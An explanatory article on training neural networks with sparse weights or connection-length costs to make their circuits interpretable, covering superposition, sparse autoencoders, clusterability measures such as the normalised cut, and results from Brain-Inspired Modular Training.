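# Training neural networks with few or local connections so that their circuits can be read

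## Why networks are hard to take apart, and what limiting connections is meant to do

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. People design this procedure but don't choose the individual weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights, and the values they produce, how a network arrives at its outputs. Most of their methods are applied after training. A smaller line of work limits the connections during training, by forcing most weights to zero or penalising long connections, in the hope that each behaviour will then depend on a small part of the network that a person can isolate and read.

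### Neurons, weights and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A weight of exactly zero removes the input's effect, so a network with many zero weights has few working connections. An ordinary network, or dense model, has almost no zero weights. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each of its neurons connects to thousands of others.

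Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each place in the list is a residual channel, and a model may have thousands of them. Every layer adds something to the list:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of the architecture. The stream at any depth equals the token's starting list plus the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so an analyst can ask what each component contributed. Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream.

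The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer is a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. Each neuron has two sets of weights, with one weight per residual channel in each set. Its reading weights determine how strongly it fires. Its writing weights form a fixed vector, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In a dense model with 2,048 channels, one neuron therefore has 2,048 reading weights and 2,048 writing weights.

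Attention moves information between tokens, and each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The entries of these lists are the head's query, key and value channels. Roughly, the queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the values determine what it copies. To score how much token 9 takes from token 4, the head multiplies token 9's query by token 4's key entry by entry and sums the products. A softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The head averages the values, weighted by these proportions, and a fourth matrix writes the average into the stream.

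A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components or represented concepts and whose edges are the flow of information between them. One well-known example, the induction circuit, uses two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence. Given "A B C A B", the first head marks each token with the token before it. The second head then finds the token marked with B, which is C, and raises the probability that C comes next.

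Naming two heads is still a coarse description, because a single dense head with 16 channels, in a model with 2,048 residual channels, holds about 131,000 weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits in the smallest units available. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a read or write of a single residual channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight. The smallest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads one channel and writes one, has three nodes and two edges.

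### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early researchers interpreting image models hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, and some neurons did. Others responded to several unrelated things, and the best-known of these fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with one meaning monosemantic. Barez and colleagues add a causal test, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if it fires strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation changes the model's behaviour on both.

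The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or channels by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two channels can represent three concepts as arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. When only the first concept is present, reading along its arrow gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −1/2, a false signal that a nonlinear function can remove by setting negative numbers to zero. When two concepts occur together, the reading for each drops from 1 to 1/2. If most concepts are absent most of the time, this happens rarely, so the network can represent a third concept with only occasional errors. However, neither channel can then be interpreted by itself.

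Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for all its concepts, so polysemanticity alone does not prove that a network has more concepts than neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (positive and negative activations taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 one OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure, and attributes the earlier results mostly to architectural faults and weak tools.

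Other recent work points the same way, with limits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned features that had largely replaced them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" on two prompts that look unrelated, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model, and its prediction error rose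 by only 2.9%. They also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. So even if most neurons turn out to have a single function, many take part in each prediction, and the number grows with the size of the model. Each of these neurons still has thousands of weights, and circuits are made of those weights.

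### Clean features and noisy connections

For most of the past few years the standard remedy for polysemantic neurons was to learn a better set of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a list of activations h from a finished model, turns it into a much longer list z in which only a few entries are active, and rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the sizes of the entries of z)

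where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, with strength λ, pushes entries of z to zero. The entries are features, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept. A transcoder uses the same trick on a computation: it takes what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, again through a few active features, so that its features can replace the block's neurons in a circuit. Cross-layer transcoders let a feature write to the MLP outputs of all later layers too.

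These tools give cleaner units, but they were built to reproduce activations, without controlling how the units connect. Gao and colleagues point to earlier circuits built from autoencoder features that had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do? (2026)* points out that a label based on the texts where a feature appears cannot specify what changes in the computation when the feature is on or off. The substitute model can also behave differently from the original. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer transformer with cross-layer transcoders, the top prediction agreed with the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

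The three arrows explain part of the noise. The strength of the connection between an early unit and a late one, called their virtual weight, is found by multiplying the early unit's writing vector by the late unit's reading vector channel by channel and adding the results. If one unit writes along the first arrow and another reads along the second, their virtual weight is −1/2, although the network has no use for that connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this an interference weight and consider such weights a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. They had turned to tracing one prompt at a time mainly to avoid them. Ignoring small weights does not solve the problem. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual virtual weights affect a trained transformer's prediction error and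 found helpful and harmful ones at every size.

*Circuit Insights (2025)* describes a transcoder feature that fires on mentions of insects that live inside plants, especially larvae. Among the features most strongly connected to it by weight, some concern related words and others mix related and unrelated ones, so the weights alone are not enough to tell which connections matter. The middle layers were even noisier.

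### The argument for a weight budget

Limiting connections during training is meant to make the model's own wiring readable, without using a second network as a stand-in. The reasoning is that a concept spread over fewer channels takes fewer weights to write and read. Suppose three neurons detect that a word is a place name and write this to the residual stream, and five neurons in later layers read it. If the concept is spread across four residual channels, each of the eight neurons needs four weights to handle it, or 32 in all. If it has one channel to itself, each neuron needs one weight, or 8 in all. For k channels, w writers and r readers, the count is k(w + r).

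In a dense model the difference doesn't matter, because all the weights exist anyway. The stream of a dense model also has no preferred axes. If every vector in it were rotated and the weights rotated to match, the outputs would stay the same, but a concept that used to sit on one channel would now lie across all 2,048. Rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros fills it in, so under a cap on the number of nonzero weights it matters whether a concept lines up with a channel. The 24 weights that the one-channel layout saves would be enough for three more concepts of the same kind, which could lower the model's prediction error. Similarly, two neurons that share a job one could do need two sets of weights. Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers under such a cap, argue that limiting each neuron to a few channels discourages the model from spreading a concept over several channels or using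 more neurons for it than it needs.

Limiting connections is a reason to expect cleaner circuits, but it doesn't guarantee them. Training lowers prediction error within the limit, and the error may be lower when concepts share channels. Suppose a stream has four channels and there are six useful concepts. If each concept gets its own channel, only four fit. If each gets a different pair of channels, all six fit, but each concept takes two weights per neuron instead of one, and concepts that share a channel can be confused when they occur together. Which layout is better depends on how much the two extra concepts improve prediction. The limit also doesn't prevent two concepts from sharing a single channel, since each would still take one weight per neuron, as it would on its own channel.

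A model with a wider residual stream has less need to represent several concepts in the same channel. Gao and colleagues widened their models while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, which reduced the overlap but did not eliminate it. Especially on harder tasks, they found concepts "smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", though much less than in dense models. They leave open whether a little superposition is simply efficient or whether their models were still too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of features a sparse autoencoder can have. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* reports that about 10% and 15% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were robustly interpretable, against about 1% in a dense one.

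A model can also meet a tight limit on connections by performing its task less well. Gao and colleagues found that, with the total size of the model fixed, cutting the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and next-token prediction worse. A small circuit in a weak model may be small because the model has learned a cruder rule, so a fair comparison between a sparse and a dense model has to match them on prediction error.

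### Few weights, short connections, few active neurons

Researchers use "sparse" for several different limits. In a weight-sparse model, most weights are zero, and the same weights are zero for every input. Researchers measure sparsity by the L0, the number of nonzero entries.

A connection cost assigns every neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training objective for each weight, equal to the weight's size times the length of its connection. Many short connections can add little to the total penalty, and a long one can remain if it helps enough. The aim is a network that divides into modules, groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest. Unlike a cap on L0, a connection cost doesn't require any particular number of weights to be zero.

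Activation sparsity limits how many neurons are active on any one input, but it does not limit the weights. If 10 of 1,000 neurons fire on each token, a different 10 may fire on the next, so every weight can be used over a whole text. A sparse autoencoder imposes this limit on a copy of the activations. Softmax linear units, an activation function from 2022 that makes neurons in a layer compete, impose it inside the model. Barez and colleagues recount that the suppressed neurons in these models kept small activations that mixed many concepts, which a later normalisation step could amplify. Gao and colleagues combine activation and weight sparsity by keeping only the largest quarter of activations at each node location in their weight-sparse models. They also found that sparser weights alone made residual stream activity sparser.

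Gao and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, as weight-dense. Such a model splits its MLP blocks into many "experts" and runs only a few of them on each token, which saves computation. Nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, so a neuron in an expert that does run is as densely connected as any other. Gao and colleagues suspect, though, that running only some experts could reduce superposition in its own way, and would like to see this approach combined with weight sparsity in one model.

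Using any of these limits requires a measure of modularity or circuit size, a training procedure that still produces a capable network, and a search that isolates the part responsible for one behaviour. Researchers then have to interpret that part, test whether the whole model relies on it, and find out how much of the result applies to the dense models that people use.

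## Measuring how modular a network's connections are

Researchers can use a network's weights alone to measure how well it divides into modules. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn the network into a graph, use a standard algorithm to divide the graph into clusters, and score the division. They compare this score with the scores of copies of the network whose weights have been shuffled.

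### The graph, the cut and the shuffles

Each neuron is a node in the graph, including the network's inputs and outputs, unless it has lost all its weights. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if the weight between them is not zero, and the edge's strength is the absolute value of that weight. The graph ignores biases. For a convolutional network (CNN), an image model that applies the same small filters across the whole picture, each node is a channel, the output of one filter. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that link them.

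A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges. For any division of the neurons into clusters, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = sum over clusters of (strength of the edges leaving the cluster ÷ total degree of the cluster's neurons)

With k clusters, the n-cut runs from 0, when no edge crosses between clusters, to k. A lower n-cut means a more modular network. Dividing it by k makes it easier to interpret, because the result is the average share of a cluster's edge strength that goes to other clusters. Putting one weakly connected neuron in its own cluster doesn't improve the score much, because all of that neuron's edges leave the cluster, so that cluster adds 1 to the n-cut.

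Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues approximate it by spectral clustering. Let A be the table of edge strengths and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm computes the matrix D⁻¹(D − A) and takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron, so every neuron gets k coordinates, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar ones. The k-means algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. Filan and colleagues use 12 clusters.

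An n-cut is hard to judge alone, since a graph with few edges, or a few very strong ones, can have a low n-cut even if it is random. Filan and colleagues therefore make 50 copies of the network, shuffling the entries of each layer's weight matrix, and compute the n-cut of each copy. Shuffling preserves each layer's set of weights but destroys their arrangement. The network's own n-cut measures its absolute clusterability. Its relative clusterability is how far that n-cut falls below those of the shuffled copies. A network that scores lower than all 50 copies has a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02.

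For example, suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, with weights ac = 3, bd = 3, ad = 1 and bc = 1. Every neuron has degree 4. If a and c form one cluster and b and d the other, the edges ad and bc cross between them, and their weights sum to 2. Each cluster has a total degree of 8, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Spectral clustering finds this division because the first eigenvector has the same entry for all four neurons, and the second has 1 for a and c and −1 for b and d.

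There are six ways to arrange two 3s and two 1s over the four connections. In two of them the 3s share no neuron, and the best n-cut is again 0.5. In the other four, both 3s are on connections to the same neuron. If that neuron is a, the degrees of a, b, c and d are 6, 2, 4 and 4, and the best n-cut is 4/10 + 4/6, or about 1.07. The average over the six arrangements is about 0.88, so the network is more modular than chance. However, a third of the arrangements have the same n-cut as the network, so four weights are too few for a convincing test.

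### What training, pruning and dropout do

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, used 4 clusters and 320 shuffles. The 2021 paper replaced it and covers more networks. Its basic test case is an MLP with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). Filan and colleagues trained each network normally, then continued training while pruning 90% of its weights. In some runs they used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. The table gives their average results for several of these networks.

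| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on random images it could not learn, pruned | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| MLP on random images it memorised, pruned | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
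| Small CNN on MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger CNN (VGG) on CIFAR-10 photographs, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Before training, the MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Training lowered these slightly, and pruning lowered them much more. Dropout widened the gap between the network and its shuffled copies, from 0.30 to 0.90 in the pruned MNIST networks. This surprised the researchers, since dropout should encourage a neuron to rely on many inputs. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al., 2022) also found that dropout sharply raised a modularity score based on how similar neurons are to one another.

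Pruning can make a network more clusterable even when the network has learned nothing. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, and accuracy stayed at chance. Pruning reduced the n-cut from 10.29, which was no better than an untrained network's, to 9.34. Shuffled copies of the pruned networks scored the same, so clusterability rose only because there were fewer weights. On MNIST, pruning without dropout reduced the n-cut by 1.14, compared with 0.95 on the random data, so most of the raw improvement from pruning is not evidence of organisation.

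When the researchers cut the random set to 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised all the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than every shuffled copy. Learning seems to produce the structure, even if what the network learns is useless on new images. A further control shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving positions. The trained networks were more clusterable than these copies too, so both which weights were removed and the sizes of the remaining ones contributed.

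These effects are small in absolute terms. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 clusters means that about 70% of the average cluster's edge strength still goes to other clusters, compared with about 86% before training. In the 2020 paper, Filan and colleagues call the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Even a statistically significant difference can be small. A ResNet-50, a large image network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, scored 4.125, and its shuffled copies scored 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The difference is about 60 standard deviations but only 1.4% of the score.

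Filan and colleagues also tested whether modularity comes from doing separate jobs in parallel. They put two half-width digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. A network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. After pruning, these networks had n-cuts 0.72 below those of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. With clothing images the two gaps were much closer, 0.41 and 0.35. In another test, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either one alone. If separate types of input produced separate modules, the mixture should have had the lowest n-cut.

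### Transformers and the residual stream

Filan and colleagues tested only image classifiers without attention. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applied the measure to DeiT-III, a vision transformer, with 12 clusters and 20 shuffled copies per MLP block. The dense model's n-cut was 0.27 below that of its shuffled copies on average across the 12 blocks. The gap was 0.45 in each of the first three blocks and 0.12 in the last. Pruning 10% or 30% of the weights and then training further left the average gap at 0.27. Pruning 70% raised it to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03 but reduced accuracy from 83.7% to 61.5%. Compared with copies in which only the surviving weights were shuffled, the gaps at 70% and 90% were 0.33 and 0.48, so much of the extra structure lay in which weights pruning had removed.

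*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score, the fraction of a layer's total squared weight that lies inside clusters. A random division into k clusters scores 1/k. With two clusters, an ordinary CNN trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. The paper reports similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

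Both groups scored parts of a transformer separately. The residual stream makes it difficult to score the whole model together, because in a graph with one node per channel, each channel's node connects to neurons and attention heads throughout the model. Zhang gives every MLP block its own copies of the channels, 768 for reading and 768 for writing, alongside 3,072 hidden neurons. This makes the clustering manageable, but the score covers a single block and leaves out attention, so it can't show whether a module in block 3 continues in block 7.

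Another problem is that a dense model's residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it can change the n-cut without changing what the model computes. Suppose a and b in the earlier example are residual channels, and c and d are neurons that read them. After the channels are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons have a weight of size 2.83 on the first new channel and 1.41 on the second, and the best n-cut rises from 0.5 to about 1.03. A low n-cut in a dense transformer therefore depends partly on the axes that training happened to produce. The problem is smaller in a weight-sparse model, where the axes are less arbitrary.

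### Choices that change the score

A clusterability test can miss modular structure if it uses too few clusters. Filan and colleagues reached the same conclusions about pruned MLPs with 4, 7 and 10 clusters as with 12. With 2 clusters, however, none of the 40 networks was significantly clusterable. The networks trained on MNIST without dropout scored 0.333 on average, against 0.330 for their shuffled copies.

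Newman's modularity Q is a common alternative that doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. Q is the share of edge strength inside clusters minus the share expected if the same neurons, with the same degrees, were connected at random. In the four-neuron example these shares are 12/16 and 8/16, so Q is 0.25. The Louvain algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q and determines the number of clusters in the process. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses the algorithm as a baseline but notes that it has limitations on neural networks, which differ from the networks it was designed for.

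Rescaling neurons can also change the n-cut. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same. Doing this to neuron c in the example raises the n-cut of those four weights from 0.5 to about 0.80. Filan and colleagues fix each neuron's scale when they train networks to be clusterable, since training could otherwise lower the score by rescaling neurons. Their scores for ordinary MLPs use the raw weights.

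Very small clusters can distort the result too. With L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, some MLPs had n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had effectively separated from the rest. Filan and colleagues reasonably retrained these networks until the score looked normal, but the reported averages therefore exclude some runs. In Zhang's pruned transformers, about 40% of clusters held less than 1% of a block's nodes, up from 20% in the dense model. The n-cut counts every cluster equally, whatever its size, so some of the measured gain may come from splitting off small groups.

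Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself sometimes doesn't give a useful picture of the network. A VGG trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout or pruning had an n-cut of 8.19, while its shuffled copies averaged 3.82. This may be because the network has a few very large weights, which shuffling scatters so that each forms a small cluster with the neurons it connects.

### Whether clusters have separate functions

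A cluster is useful for interpretability only if it does something a person can describe. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters in MLPs and CNNs meet this condition in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They split each cluster by layer and compared every resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

One test removed a group of neurons and measured the loss of accuracy. In networks of every size tested, clusters were among the most damaging groups to remove more often than chance would predict. But the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. On a scale where 1 means as important as a random group, clusters taken from the weights of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet averaged about 1.2, while those from the VGG trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.68. So the method finds some important groups, but many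 of the others matter less than neurons picked at random.

Hod and colleagues also tested whether the neurons in a cluster work on the same thing. If a cluster handled dogs, for example, removing it should hurt accuracy on dogs much more than on other classes. But in every network, removing a cluster spread the damage across classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random group. Another test generated an image to excite a whole group as strongly as possible, which should work only if the neurons respond to related things. Clusters did better than random groups on this test, but for clusters based on weights the advantage was at most about 20%. Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to pick out groups worth studying, but the tests don't identify what a group does.

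In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built the modules into the network. They connected two groups of 100 neurons, gave each group its own handwritten digit, and trained the network to output one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even. The only information the groups needed to exchange was whether each digit was odd. They varied the number of connections between the groups. With two equal groups, Q can't exceed 0.5. On two of their three measures, the groups began to specialise in their own digits only when Q was above 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them were present. At Q = 0.35, which most analysts would call strongly modular, the groups could show almost no specialisation.

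Training networks for modularity, which the next section covers, has given mixed results on this point. Golechha and colleagues first reported that clusters in a CNN trained to be clusterable specialised in particular labels, with one cluster necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. In a later abstract posted by the MATS research programme, they report that such models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits". *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) also found that a clusterability penalty did not give clusters meaningful roles, and that it reduced accuracy.

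Rossigneux and Haroun define modules by use instead. They divide a layer into groups and let only the most active group respond to each image, with a penalty that keeps all the groups in use. Image classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. The groups specialise, but the method doesn't limit the weights, so each group can still be as hard to read as a dense network.

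Weights can also become more modular without the sets of nodes behind a network's decisions becoming smaller or more separate. Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes behind the decision for each of 100 image classes. These sets held 15.0% of the nodes on average in the dense transformer and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the models pruned by 70% and 90%. The sets for different classes overlapped at least as much in the pruned models as in the dense one. Zhang suggests that pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, whereas training with a limit on weights might organise it differently.

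A graph with one node per neuron can also miss modules, because a network can keep two functions separate without giving them separate neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and chose two that require no common computation. They looked for two parts of the network where removing one harmed only the first task and removing the other harmed only the second. In networks with the tanh activation function, no grouping of neurons achieved this, and the best had a separation score of 0.08. Allowing a rotation of the neurons' activity raised the score to 0.37, and allowing a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. However, their method requires specifying both tasks in advance to find the right rotation, whereas clustering the weights requires no information about what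 the network does.

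## Training with a cost on the length of connections

Swapping two neurons in the same layer of an ordinary network, along with all their weights, changes neither the network's outputs nor the usual penalties on the size of its weights. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favour placing neurons that work together near each other. In a brain, however, a long nerve fibre uses energy and space and delays the signal. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjectured that this is why brains are more modular than artificial networks. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), gives each neuron a position and penalises each connection according to the distance between the neurons it joins. Other researchers use no positions and instead penalise the weights between clusters of neurons.

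### How Brain-Inspired Modular Training works

BIMT lays the network out in a plane, with each layer as a row. Neuron j in a row of n neurons has position x = j/n, so positions run from 0 to 1. A connection between neurons at positions x and x′ in adjacent rows has the length

d = A · |x − x′| + y*

where A sets how much sideways distance counts and y* is the gap between rows. The paper's equations apply A twice, once to the positions and once to the length, whereas this formula applies it once. Anyone reusing the published value, A = 2, should check the code, because a doubled A would act like 4.

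Training then minimises

loss = prediction loss + λ · (sum of d · |w| over all weights + sum of y* · |b| over all biases)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is 0, all connections have the same length and the penalty becomes ordinary L1 regularisation, which charges for the size of each weight wherever it is. With A = 2 and y* = 0.5, the settings for several of the experiments, a weight of size 1 costs 0.5 if it joins two neurons at the same position and 2.5 if it crosses the whole width of the network.

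Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, often can't shorten connections by itself. Suppose a neuron at position 0 reads a positive input at position 1 and writes to an output at position 1, with a weight of 1 on each connection. The two connections have a total cost of 5. An unused neuron at position 1 could produce the same output at a total cost of 1. To switch gradually without changing the output, training would have to shrink both of the first neuron's weights to a and grow both of the second neuron's weights to b, with a² + b² = 1. The total cost, 5a + b, rises from 5 to about 5.1 before it falls, so gradient descent doesn't make the switch.

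BIMT gets past such barriers by swapping neurons. A swap moves two neurons within a layer along with their weights, so it changes the length of connections but not the outputs. Trying every possible order would take too long, so Liu and colleagues score each neuron's importance:

score = sum of the sizes of its incoming weights + sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

Every 200 training steps, the algorithm takes the k neurons with the highest scores in each layer, where k was 6 or 30 in the experiments. For each one, it finds the swap that would give the lowest connection cost and makes that swap if it lowers the cost. It can also reorder the inputs and the outputs, unless their order matters, as it does for the pixels of an image.

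Liu and colleagues compared the components of BIMT on a small regression problem, in which a network had to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. Full BIMT gave the simplest network, with two parallel modules, and a lower error than L1 alone. They then deleted the smallest weights from each network and measured how the error rose. Networks trained with L1 and the length cost but no swaps tolerated this pruning as well as those trained with full BIMT, and both tolerated it better than those trained with plain L1. So in this test, the length cost made the network smaller, and the swaps mostly made its layout easier to read.

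### Results on small tasks

Liu and colleagues ran each experiment on a laptop processor in two hours or less. The table gives the prediction error (loss) or accuracy with and without BIMT.

| Task | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
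| Separating two crescents of points (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression by a small transformer (loss) | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| MNIST digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The formulas had a known structure that the network could learn. In one task, the two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, shared no inputs, and the trained network split into two parallel modules. In another, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one hidden layer kept only three active neurons, one for each square. For the distance formula, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), a late layer had a single active neuron, whose activation closely tracked the quantity under the root.

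These networks are small enough to write out as equations, which also makes their errors visible. One approximates x² as −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ is the network's activation function, σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This gives 0.98 at x = 1 but 0.83 at x = −1. The loss on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, so the simple wiring came partly from a less accurate calculation.

A network trained on addition modulo 59 (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59) formed three modules. Two arrange the 59 numbers in a circle, and the third arranges them in a three-dimensional bow tie. Earlier researchers needed further analysis to find such circles in trained networks, but here the circles lined up with individual neurons. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. The modules seem to add up partial evidence, and none does a separate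 job that a person could study alone. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but two voters who agree would still win if a third dropped out.

For permutations of four objects, the network had to combine two of the 24 possible reorderings into one. It kept nine active input neurons, the same as the number of entries in a known description of these permutations as 3 × 3 matrices. One neuron was 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. The matching count is suggestive, but the best linear transformation from the matrices to the learned numbers left an error of 56%, so the network did not simply learn the matrices.

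On MNIST, each layer of the network was a grid, and the whole network was laid out in three dimensions. The network learned to ignore pixels at the edge that are always blank, and swapping neurons put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other. Accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, so the network made a third more mistakes.

Liu and colleagues adapted the method to transformers by treating every parameter matrix as a layer of connections and allowing swaps only between neurons in the same attention head or between whole heads in a layer. Residual channels have to keep the same order in every layer, since all the layers share them. The researchers also removed layer normalisation, which rescales activations, because it works against sparsity. Their two-layer model saw one example of a number multiplied by an unknown factor and had to multiply a new number by the same factor. The wiring showed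 which channels the model used, but no single channel held the factor. Pairs of channels encoded it nonlinearly.

### Later tests of the method

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT makes it easier for software to find circuits. Nainani trained five MLPs on MNIST: a dense network, and networks trained with L1 alone, L1 and the length cost, L1 and swaps, and full BIMT. The search ran each network on an image of a 3 and replaced one activation at a time with its value on an image of an 8. The circuit was made up of the neurons whose replacement moved the output closest to the output for the 8.

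On this task, the BIMT circuit's outputs differed from the full network's by 1.27, compared with 2.34 for L1 alone and 8.94 for the dense network. The BIMT circuit was also the sparsest, at 98.6%, compared with 95.5% for L1 and 86.4% for the dense network. On a second task, which compared 4s with 9s, BIMT and L1 were nearly tied at 1.33 and 1.38, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the improvement over the dense network thus came from penalising weights, and the length cost and swaps added less. Nainani describes the 3-and-8 circuit as a detector of circles, but the test only shows that it helps to tell an 8 from a 3.

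Nainani also reports slightly faster searches, which took 93.8 seconds for BIMT and 95.4 for the dense network. Swapping greatly lengthened training and raised the memory it needed to almost 1.5 times that of the other networks.

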